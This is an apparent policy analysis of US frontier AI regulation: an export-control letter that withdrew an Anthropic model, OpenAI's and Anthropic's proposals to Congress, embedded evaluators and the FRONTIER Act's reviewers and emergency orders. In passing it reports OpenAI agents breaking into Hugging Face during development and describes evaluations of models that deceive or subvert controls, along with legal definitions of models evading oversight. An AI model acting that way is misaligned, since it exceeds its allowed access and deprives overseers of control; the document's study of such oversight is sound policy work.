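The events of June suggest that a voluntary system backed by discretionary powers can restrict developers more than a statute would, and less predictably. Even people who dislike regulation might therefore prefer legislation. S. 2938 would let Larch release its model whatever the testers found. In June, one official's letter led Anthropic to withdraw a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, although the policy in force disclaimed licensing.

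The argument is right about predictability. Developers cannot read the NSA's threshold, and no public standard sets how serious a weakness must be before the government acts. Kessler said that the Fable letter did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. According to a Cato Institute commentary, the rule of law also requires the government to treat like cases alike. If Fable's hacking ability justified the order, other companies with similar models should have received letters too.

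It is less clear that government discretion restricts developers more overall than a licensing law would. Fable was offline for 18 days and GPT-5.6 reached the general public 13 days late, whereas a licensing law could delay every frontier model for months. Lutnick could also reverse his decision as quickly as he had made it. The informal system probably delays most releases less than licensing would, but it is much riskier for a developer that angers or alarms the government.

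A statute would not fix this by itself. If S. 2938 had been in force on 12 June, Lutnick could still have sent the same letter, because nothing in the bill limits export controls. Congress would have to restrict the older powers or give officials clearer ones to use instead, such as the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act.

Unpredictable enforcement could also damage the research. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness, and within days customers everywhere had lost access to the model. Testers may now hesitate to report minor findings, and developers may become more careful about whom they let test. Anthropic has started drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score a method of bypassing safeguards by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. If the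 government adopted such a scale and said what score would lead it to act, testers would have less reason to withhold findings.

### The four questions under the June order

The June framework and the September accord are voluntary, but Kessler's warning gives developers of powerful closed models a strong reason to join the framework.

The order does not require developers to delay a release. A developer that uses the full window gives the government 30 days before trusted partners get the model, and the public waits longer.

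The executive order does not allow the government to block a release because of a bad evaluation result. The Commerce Department has shown that it can use export controls to act on a finding even after release, though courts may reject its legal theory.

The government uses the findings to protect computer networks and to help choose who gets early access. Developers can use them to improve their safeguards, but Congress and the public have no right to see the findings.

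## What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked Congress to require

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each asked Congress to make outside evaluation compulsory. Both want developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They disagree about whether a bad test result should be able to stop a release. OpenAI published its proposal on 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order. Anthropic's followed on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter led the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

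### OpenAI's compulsory test

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law that includes a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. The national law would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

The main addition is testing by CAISI. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate each model before public release. CAISI could recommend stronger safeguards but could not approve or block a release. That decision would stay with the developer, who would have to publish CAISI's findings and the developer's response to them. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

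OpenAI's proposal resembles S. 2938 but would fix two of its faults by setting a time limit for the tests and making the findings public. It does not specify a number of days, a compute threshold or a way to appeal. An appeal matters less when officials cannot refuse a release, though a developer that had to publish a mistaken finding about its own model might want one.

OpenAI would have private organisations certified by CAISI periodically assess in-house use, as a separate process. They would also look at recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

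### Anthropic's power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic now wants more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules were likely to miss them. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where under a rigid list of requirements 95 per cent of the compliance effort could go to things that turned out to matter little. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded him that the risks had arrived. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with releases "blocked or reversed" when models fall short of high safety standards.

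Under Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), the law would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover capable developers with low revenue, which SB 53 mostly exempts.

Covered companies would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the company's most capable models, and would publish a review saying whether it agreed with the report.

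A government agency could act in any of four situations:

- The company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator had found that the models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with their safeguards on.

The remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic presents all this as a set of options and accepts that Congress might start with something lighter. The options also include making the agency go to court for every remedy, forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk, and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike. Lutnick's letter would have violated all three limits, though limits on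 a new agency would not by themselves bind the Commerce Department.

The framework is weaker than Amodei's essay on timing. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before airlines may fly it, but the framework does not require outside tests to be finished before a given model is released. The evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly report, and the ban applies to "further" models. Under a literal reading, the agency might be able to act against a dangerous model only after customers had it. Congress would have to settle whether the scheme is a licence required before release or a power to recall models afterwards.

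| | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Most capable" models, with no figure | Over 10^25 operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |
| Outside tester | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | A qualified private evaluator or a government agency |
| Deadline | Congress sets one, and the developer may release if CAISI misses it | None tied to a release |
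| Effect of a bad result | Developer publishes it and decides | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on use |
| Appeal | None described | Fast-track court review |
| State law | Preempts laws on the same risks | Preempts narrowly, and only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |

### Larch's model under each proposal

Suppose Congress adopts OpenAI's plan with a 30-day deadline. Larch gives CAISI its new model on 20 February and plans to release it on 22 March. CAISI finds that the model can attack two of the ten simulated utility networks even with its safeguards on, and recommends stronger ones. Larch can still release the model unchanged on 22 March if it publishes the finding and explains its response.

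Publishing the finding would have some effect. Water utilities would read it, and because OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability, so would the lawyers of anyone an attacker later harmed. Federal agencies could still use the model. OpenAI would require the frontier systems they use to have undergone a recognised evaluation, but it does not say that the systems must have done well.

If a backlog keeps CAISI from starting by 22 March, Larch can release the model with no finding to publish. The federal ban would then matter more, because agencies could not use the model until a recognised tester had evaluated it.

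Under Anthropic's plan, Larch hires an evaluator. If the evaluator concludes that the two simulated networks show a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency can sue, and a court could then fine Larch, bar its next release or, in an extreme case, restrict this model. If the evaluator concludes that they don't, the agency may have to leave Larch alone even if its own experts disagree. If Larch gave the evaluator only four days, the agency could act on that alone, a remedy that testers who get too little time don't have today.

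The evaluator's choice of words would therefore have legal consequences, and Larch would have a strong reason to pick a lenient evaluator. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Even an honest evaluator might hesitate to use the word "significant" if doing so could take a product off the market. Less depends on the finding under OpenAI's plan, so the plan offers weaker protection but is probably better as research.

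### Tests that do not exist yet

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's plan is a provision-by-provision markup from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank (Khan, 2026). The markup shares its title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, with OpenAI's document. Khan mainly objects that the plan relies on measurements that do not exist. Researchers have no agreed tests for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI would leave CAISI to develop them later with the companies' help. Until then, a duty to monitor these risks cannot bind anyone. OpenAI also leaves "severe risk" undefined. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still have not settled which incidents count.

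The objection applies at least as strongly to Anthropic's plan. Loss of control and automated research are two of the four risks it covers, and a finding under the plan could lead to a ban.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that a usable threshold is still far off. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research, with more access than almost any outsider has had. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's best estimate, which was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

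METR's main benchmark index gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If a law required action once AI had doubled the pace of research, whether Anthropic had met that threshold could depend on the choice of statistical method.

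Anthropic and METR also read the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A disagreement like this is useful to a legislature trying to understand the technology but would be a poor basis for a court order.

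Testing for hacking is more developed than testing for the other risks, as the CAISI and UK tests of Kimi K3 showed, although Khan says that evaluators lack agreed methods for hacking too. Congress could attach legal consequences to hacking tests first and treat work on the other risks as research until the methods improve.

### A deadline and a small agency

Khan's second objection is that OpenAI's deadline would let developers release a model whenever CAISI ran out of time, so the strength of the duty would depend on CAISI's capacity and would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. CAISI also could not block a release, so Khan describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". "Well-funded" is optimistic given CAISI's present budget, and Khan doubts that the increase in the draft Great American AI Act would remove the main constraint, which is hiring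 experts whom the companies can pay far more.

Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. A single fixed-length extension seems reasonable. Repeated extensions would bring back the open-ended wait in S. 2938, and queues at a tester are one of the main ways testing delays products.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says that CAISI can shift frontier safety toward "preventing harm before it occurs" and away from relying mainly on accountability afterwards. That is hard to reconcile with a plan in which only the developer can hold back its model. CAISI's findings might persuade a developer to wait, but if they did not, the main remedies left would be publicity and lawsuits after the fact. Khan considers relying on accountability afterwards workable for most risks but inadequate for catastrophes.

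Congress could preempt state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to build the tests and certify the assessors. In the meantime, California's law would no longer apply to the overlapping risks, and the federal system would not yet work. Anthropic says that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and that complying with federal law should not give a company immunity. These conditions guard against a weak federal law, but they still allow a gap because Congress can enact strict rules long before an agency can apply them. Congress could prevent this gap by delaying preemption until CAISI has evaluated its first few models.

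### Do testing rules protect large companies?

When large companies ask for regulation, critics often suspect them of wanting rules their rivals cannot afford to follow. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" for startups trying to join the frontier. OpenAI replies that a law should cover only the gravest risks, spare startups unnecessary barriers and avoid "locking today's industry structure into law". Khan answers that OpenAI states this principle but designs nothing to secure it. Whether the principle holds will depend on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI specifies neither.

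Anthropic's proposed duties would apply only to companies that earn half a billion dollars or spend a billion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. A company above Anthropic's threshold could easily pay for that, though its own engineers' time would cost more.

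But the standard for an adequate evaluation could rise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or 40 per cent of the annual revenue of a company just above the threshold. The money is meant to build up a field, not to pay for one review. Still, if regulators came to expect effort on that scale, few newcomers could match it.

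*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), offers some indirect support for the critics. It finds that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Such rules add little work for established developers, who already do most of what the rules require, but a newcomer has to build it all from nothing. This pattern does not show that the large companies planned it, since legislators also have good reasons to require what they know can be done.

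The more serious worry is that developers could influence the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measuring recursive self-improvement, using data the developers supply. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. The government could pay a startup's testing fees, but it would struggle to notice if a benchmark favored the companies that helped write it. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent researchers validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. Khan also interprets OpenAI's request for "legal certainty" when companies collaborate on safety as a request for protection from antitrust law. Rivals could misuse that protection to coordinate their releases.

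The objection about cost is therefore fairly weak against Anthropic's plan, and it is impossible to say how strong it is against OpenAI's. Exempting smaller companies is also risky, because one of them might train a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic acknowledges that training such a model may come to require less computing power, and suggests that the law might later need a threshold based on what models can do.

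### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies can give outside evaluators access without a law requiring it, and in September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Outside evaluators had usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

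Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Сизов (2026) quotes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

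For METR's November assessment, which began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. This is probably because the earlier report was about the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, while the November assessment dealt with the speed of a company's research, which is one of its most valuable secrets.

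Readers of the November report therefore have an independent opinion they cannot check. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders cannot repeat an analysis when they cannot see most of its key evidence. Giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy of the report, as Khan suggested for company safety reports, would help.

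OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's staff have six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

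In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that this fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that they lacked employee-level access. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's work, possibly so far that Apollo could not tell whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect this.

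The public learned of this during the pilot, partly because of the contract. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. This right is valuable because readers who know what Apollo could not see will not mistake an inconclusive study for evidence that there are no problems.

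Payment is another weak point. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR took no money for its November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. A law would do little about the social ties, because its evaluators would come from the same small field.

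The point about authority is stronger. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A statute could take away that choice, but it would not necessarily give the public more to read, since Anthropic's own proposal to Congress would also forbid evaluators to disclose confidential information. Even with a legal right to everything it saw at Anthropic, METR might still have had to leave much of it out of what it published.

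## The FRONTIER Act: licensed reviewers and emergency orders

OpenAI asked Congress for a mandatory test that could not stop a release, while Anthropic wanted bad findings to have legal force. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, borrows from both approaches but separates assessment from the power to suspend models. Government-licensed private reviewers would regularly assess the largest developers but would have no power over releases. The commerce secretary could suspend any frontier model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

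Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like S. 2938, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### From the June draft to the bill

The bill grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026). That draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also covered schools, jobs and research. Its frontier AI section would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed reviewer, called an independent verification organization (IVO). CAISI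 would have licensed the IVOs, and the draft would have authorised a much larger budget for CAISI than it has today. The draft did not give anyone the power to suspend a dangerous model.

Industry and consumer groups both criticized the draft. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce them, the rules would be "just words on paper". The draft's preemption of state laws drew the fiercest opposition. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the later bill.

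Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, with narrower preemption and a new power to issue emergency orders. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) authorises no money. It also moves the licensing of IVOs from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. Parshall (2026), in *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls this official "an at-will appointee with no budget". Branch's complaint about staff therefore applies more strongly to the bill than to the draft.

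The sponsors also dropped a rule that would have kept research and regulation separate. The June draft would have barred any government from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave CAISI. That might have encouraged companies to be candid, but it was hard to reconcile with CAISI's duty to refer some matters to the attorney general. Because the bill omits the rule, the commerce secretary could base an emergency order on an IVO's findings.

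### Three tiers of developer

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register; report on the risks of internal use every three months |
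| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment |

Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower tiers. Parshall estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. Obernolte says that Congress must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill puts its heaviest duties on companies that can easily afford them.

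As in Illinois, the auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so one as thin as xAI's might not comply.

A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would have only the basic duties. King would make either test sufficient, as Anthropic's proposal does. He also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better training methods produced equally dangerous models with less computing power.

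### Licensing the reviewers

The bill would license reviewers rather than models. An organisation applying to become an IVO would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would check that developers correct problems, and its staff's qualifications. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan as a whole is "adequate to ensure" acceptable safeguards in the models it assesses. No reviewer can ensure that, because reviewers can recommend safeguards but cannot install them. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably assess whether the applicant's methods were good enough to detect bad safeguards.

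King traces the scheme to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Under that proposal, government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent reviewer. But a developer might well want a lenient reviewer, and the bill lets each developer choose its own IVO.

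Lawsuits would do little to keep IVOs strict, because the bill makes these reviewers immune from almost all claims if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, however, describes the reviewers as "accountable for real-world outcomes" in *What They’re Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

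Accountability would have to come from the IVO's licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception, which the June draft lacked, gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems early. It also gives the IVO a reason to protect itself by making many minor recommendations, which would make the serious ones harder to find in its report.

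### The review cycle

If Larch is in the top tier, it must give its IVO prompt access to the unredacted records, staff, systems and other information the IVO reasonably needs. Larch can impose security rules to protect its secrets, but the IVO's report must describe any material limits on its access. The review covers Larch's in-house use of models as well as the models it sells.

The IVO decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. One cycle might run like this:

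- On 1 March, the IVO sends its report to Larch and the Under Secretary at the same time.
- By 15 March, Larch tells the IVO in writing how it will respond to the recommendations.
- By 22 March, the IVO gives Larch a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
- By 31 March, Larch sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

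Larch therefore can't keep a bad report from the government while it negotiates with the reviewer. Larch redacts the public copy, but the Under Secretary can read the full version and decide whether Larch removed too much. The Illinois law has no comparable check.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. If the first licence came out on the same day as the rules, developers could wait about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one. If no IVO with room for a client obtained a licence, the duty to hire one would never start.

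### Releasing a model without approval

Larch plans to release its new model on 22 March, the day the IVO's opinion is due. By then Larch must publish a transparency report on the model, including the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which it used outside evaluators. It does not need anyone's approval, so it can still release the model that afternoon even if the IVO's opinion is that its safeguards are inadequate.

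Larch could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or missing a deadline. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the IVO's advice.

The Act also doesn't require the IVO to test each model before release, or Larch to wait while it does. Larch could finish a model in April and sell it for months before the next regular report. An IVO with continuing access might notice a danger sooner, and it would have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that a new capability had overturned its earlier conclusion. The Under Secretary could also order an additional assessment at any time.

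As under SB 53, giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment. Larch can therefore let its IVO, CAISI or an academic group test the model without first publishing a transparency report. Giving water utilities early access so they can find and fix their own weaknesses probably would count, because they would be using the model. But the bill lets a developer postpone the public report when it deploys a model confidentially for security reasons, provided it sends the report to the Under Secretary by the time it deploys the model.

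### When is a catastrophic risk acceptable?

The IVO must judge whether Larch achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Some such weighing is unavoidable, since ignoring benefits would rule out any model with the slightest chance of causing a disaster, but the calculation is difficult.

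In the simplest version, the risk is acceptable if the benefits, B, are greater than the probability of a catastrophe, p, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. The highest acceptable probability is therefore B / L.

Suppose Larch's model will bring $2 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe is an attack on water utilities that would cause $40 billion in damage. The highest acceptable probability of the attack is 2 / 40, or 5 per cent. A model with a 4 per cent chance of causing it would pass, because the expected loss of $1.6 billion is less than the benefits. People who depend on those utilities might reasonably object, especially as most of the benefits would go to Larch and its customers.

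Now suppose the danger is an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, which is near the figures US agencies use, the loss is $10 trillion and the highest acceptable probability is 1 in 5,000. An IVO would pass the model if it put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and fail it if it put the chance at 1 in 1,000. No existing test can determine which estimate is right. Even METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models covered a wide range, and that speed is far easier to measure than the chance of an event that has never happened.

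The benefits are also uncertain. If Larch persuades the IVO that they are worth $4 billion, the acceptable probability of a pandemic doubles without any change to the safeguards. The definition also doesn't specify whether to compare Larch's model with having no model at all or with a similar one that customers could buy from a rival. The added benefit and the added risk might both be close to zero when compared with a rival's model.

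The Under Secretary could reduce these problems by setting some of the assumptions by regulation. They are also less serious in this bill than they would be in a licensing law, because an IVO's unfavourable opinion does not block a release. An honest IVO could describe the dangers, explain its assumptions and admit that the total is a guess. If Congress later made the same test a condition of release, a company's ability to sell its product would depend on that guess.

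### What an emergency order could do

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover every frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

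- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The bill defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending". Those words describe the risk, so a model that creates a material risk today might qualify even if a disaster is unlikely soon. A court might insist on a meaning closer to the ordinary one, since these are emergency orders. The finding also doesn't depend on the model's benefits, so the secretary could suspend a model that an IVO had found acceptable because its benefits outweighed its dangers.

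The secretary could issue a narrow order that stops Larch from selling to certain customers or requires a particular safeguard. The secretary could also act on a finding about a model before its release and ban Larch from releasing it. But an order could not recall weights that a developer had already published.

If an IVO decides that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours. Parshall points out that this is the only mandatory warning to the secretary that could prompt an emergency order, and it covers only the top tier. Smaller developers must report serious incidents to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass them on. The secretary does not have to act on any warning.

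In tests, Larch attacked two of ten simulated networks with its safeguards on, but the secretary would still have to explain why a real attack was likely enough and harmful enough to meet the definition. Before making the full finding, the secretary must apply any relevant testing methods the Commerce Department has published. If there are none, the bill requires no technical assessment, so a secretary who wants more discretion has a reason to discourage research on testing methods.

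### How orders end

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement. Larch would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order could last up to 45 days.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 25 March. Larch has ten days to ask for a hearing and asks for one on 27 March. The secretary must decide by 26 April, after showing Larch the information behind the order and proving that adequate evidence supports it. This protection is weakened because the secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary has chosen, is reviewing the secretary's own order.

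If the secretary upholds the order on 26 April, a final order must follow by 3 May or Larch can resume. The final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days, in this case to 1 August. The secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Larch can ask the secretary to lift the order at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

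Larch could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The order would stay in force meanwhile unless the court decided otherwise. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge assessed the risk differently.

Courts could not ordinarily review a provisional order until a final one followed. If the secretary let the provisional order expire after 45 days, Larch might lose a product launch and never get a ruling on whether the order was lawful. The secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts and would have to notify Congress within three days, but neither rule would compensate Larch. The bill does let developers argue in court that section 8 itself is unconstitutional. If a court accepted that releasing a model is speech, the lack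 of prompt review would be a serious weakness, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in Freedman v. Maryland.

Congress could fix this by allowing immediate review of provisional orders while leaving them in force until the court ruled. The government could still act within hours.

### Closing off other federal powers

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other federal restriction imposed for that reason. Supporters of predictable rules should like this provision, since it would replace improvised orders with a process that includes deadlines, reasons and a hearing.

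Section 8 might not have prevented the June letter about Claude Fable 5, however. An official could avoid it by citing a less serious risk, such as a foreign military using the model. The government could then still use export controls, without the protections in the FRONTIER Act. It would have to follow the stricter procedure for the gravest dangers but could use the older, looser one for smaller dangers. A better provision would cover any restriction based on what a model can do.

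### Which state testing rules would survive?

Federal preemption affects who can gather evidence about AI models, as well as who can regulate them. If Congress prevents states from requiring outside tests and does not require them itself, developers can release models that no outsider has examined. This could happen under the FRONTIER Act, because most developers would not need an IVO and even the largest could release a model between reviews.

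The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It defined development to include evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it met safety thresholds, so states could not have required developers to test their models before release. The ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

The introduced bill is narrower than the draft in most respects. It covers disclosure by developers, assessment by outsiders, and incident reporting, all only for catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and presumably require outside tests for problems such as discrimination. But the bill is more explicit than the draft about outside evaluation for catastrophic risk. It names state requirements to give evaluators access to a model or its weights, and to obtain approval before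 release. The bill has no end date.

The bill does not clearly cover a state release ban like SB 1047's, which required no outside test before release and so might fall outside all three subjects. A state could then punish a dangerous release but could not require an independent test of whether the model was dangerous. The sponsors probably did not intend this result, and a court might avoid it by holding that a state release ban conflicted with the federal scheme as a whole.

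It is also unclear whether the bill would block state laws already in force. It bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, which suggests that the sponsors would disagree. They should specify in the bill whether it applies to existing laws.

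If the bill does preempt existing state laws, it would leave the same kind of gap as OpenAI's plan. Preemption would take effect at enactment, but the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would begin a year later, and the IVO reviews probably later still. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise welcomes the bill, wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Parshall adds that preemption isn't tied to the federal duties, so the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the disclosure rules.

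### Bullock's criticisms and the later text

Bullock thought the June draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it preempted state laws. He expected courts to look at what a state law did in practice, whatever its wording. The draft could then have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child abuse material, and perhaps rules on children's chatbots that companies could meet only by changing how they train their models. He worried even more about laws that states might need to pass by 2029 as AI became more dangerous.

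The bill largely addresses the first concern by limiting preemption to catastrophic risk and protecting child safety laws, but it only partly addresses the concern about future laws. States would keep their freedom in most areas, but they would lose power over outside evaluation for catastrophic risk permanently instead of for three years. The bill comes close to a trade Bullock had said he would accept, in which federal rules on auditing, disclosure and incidents would replace state rules on the same subjects.

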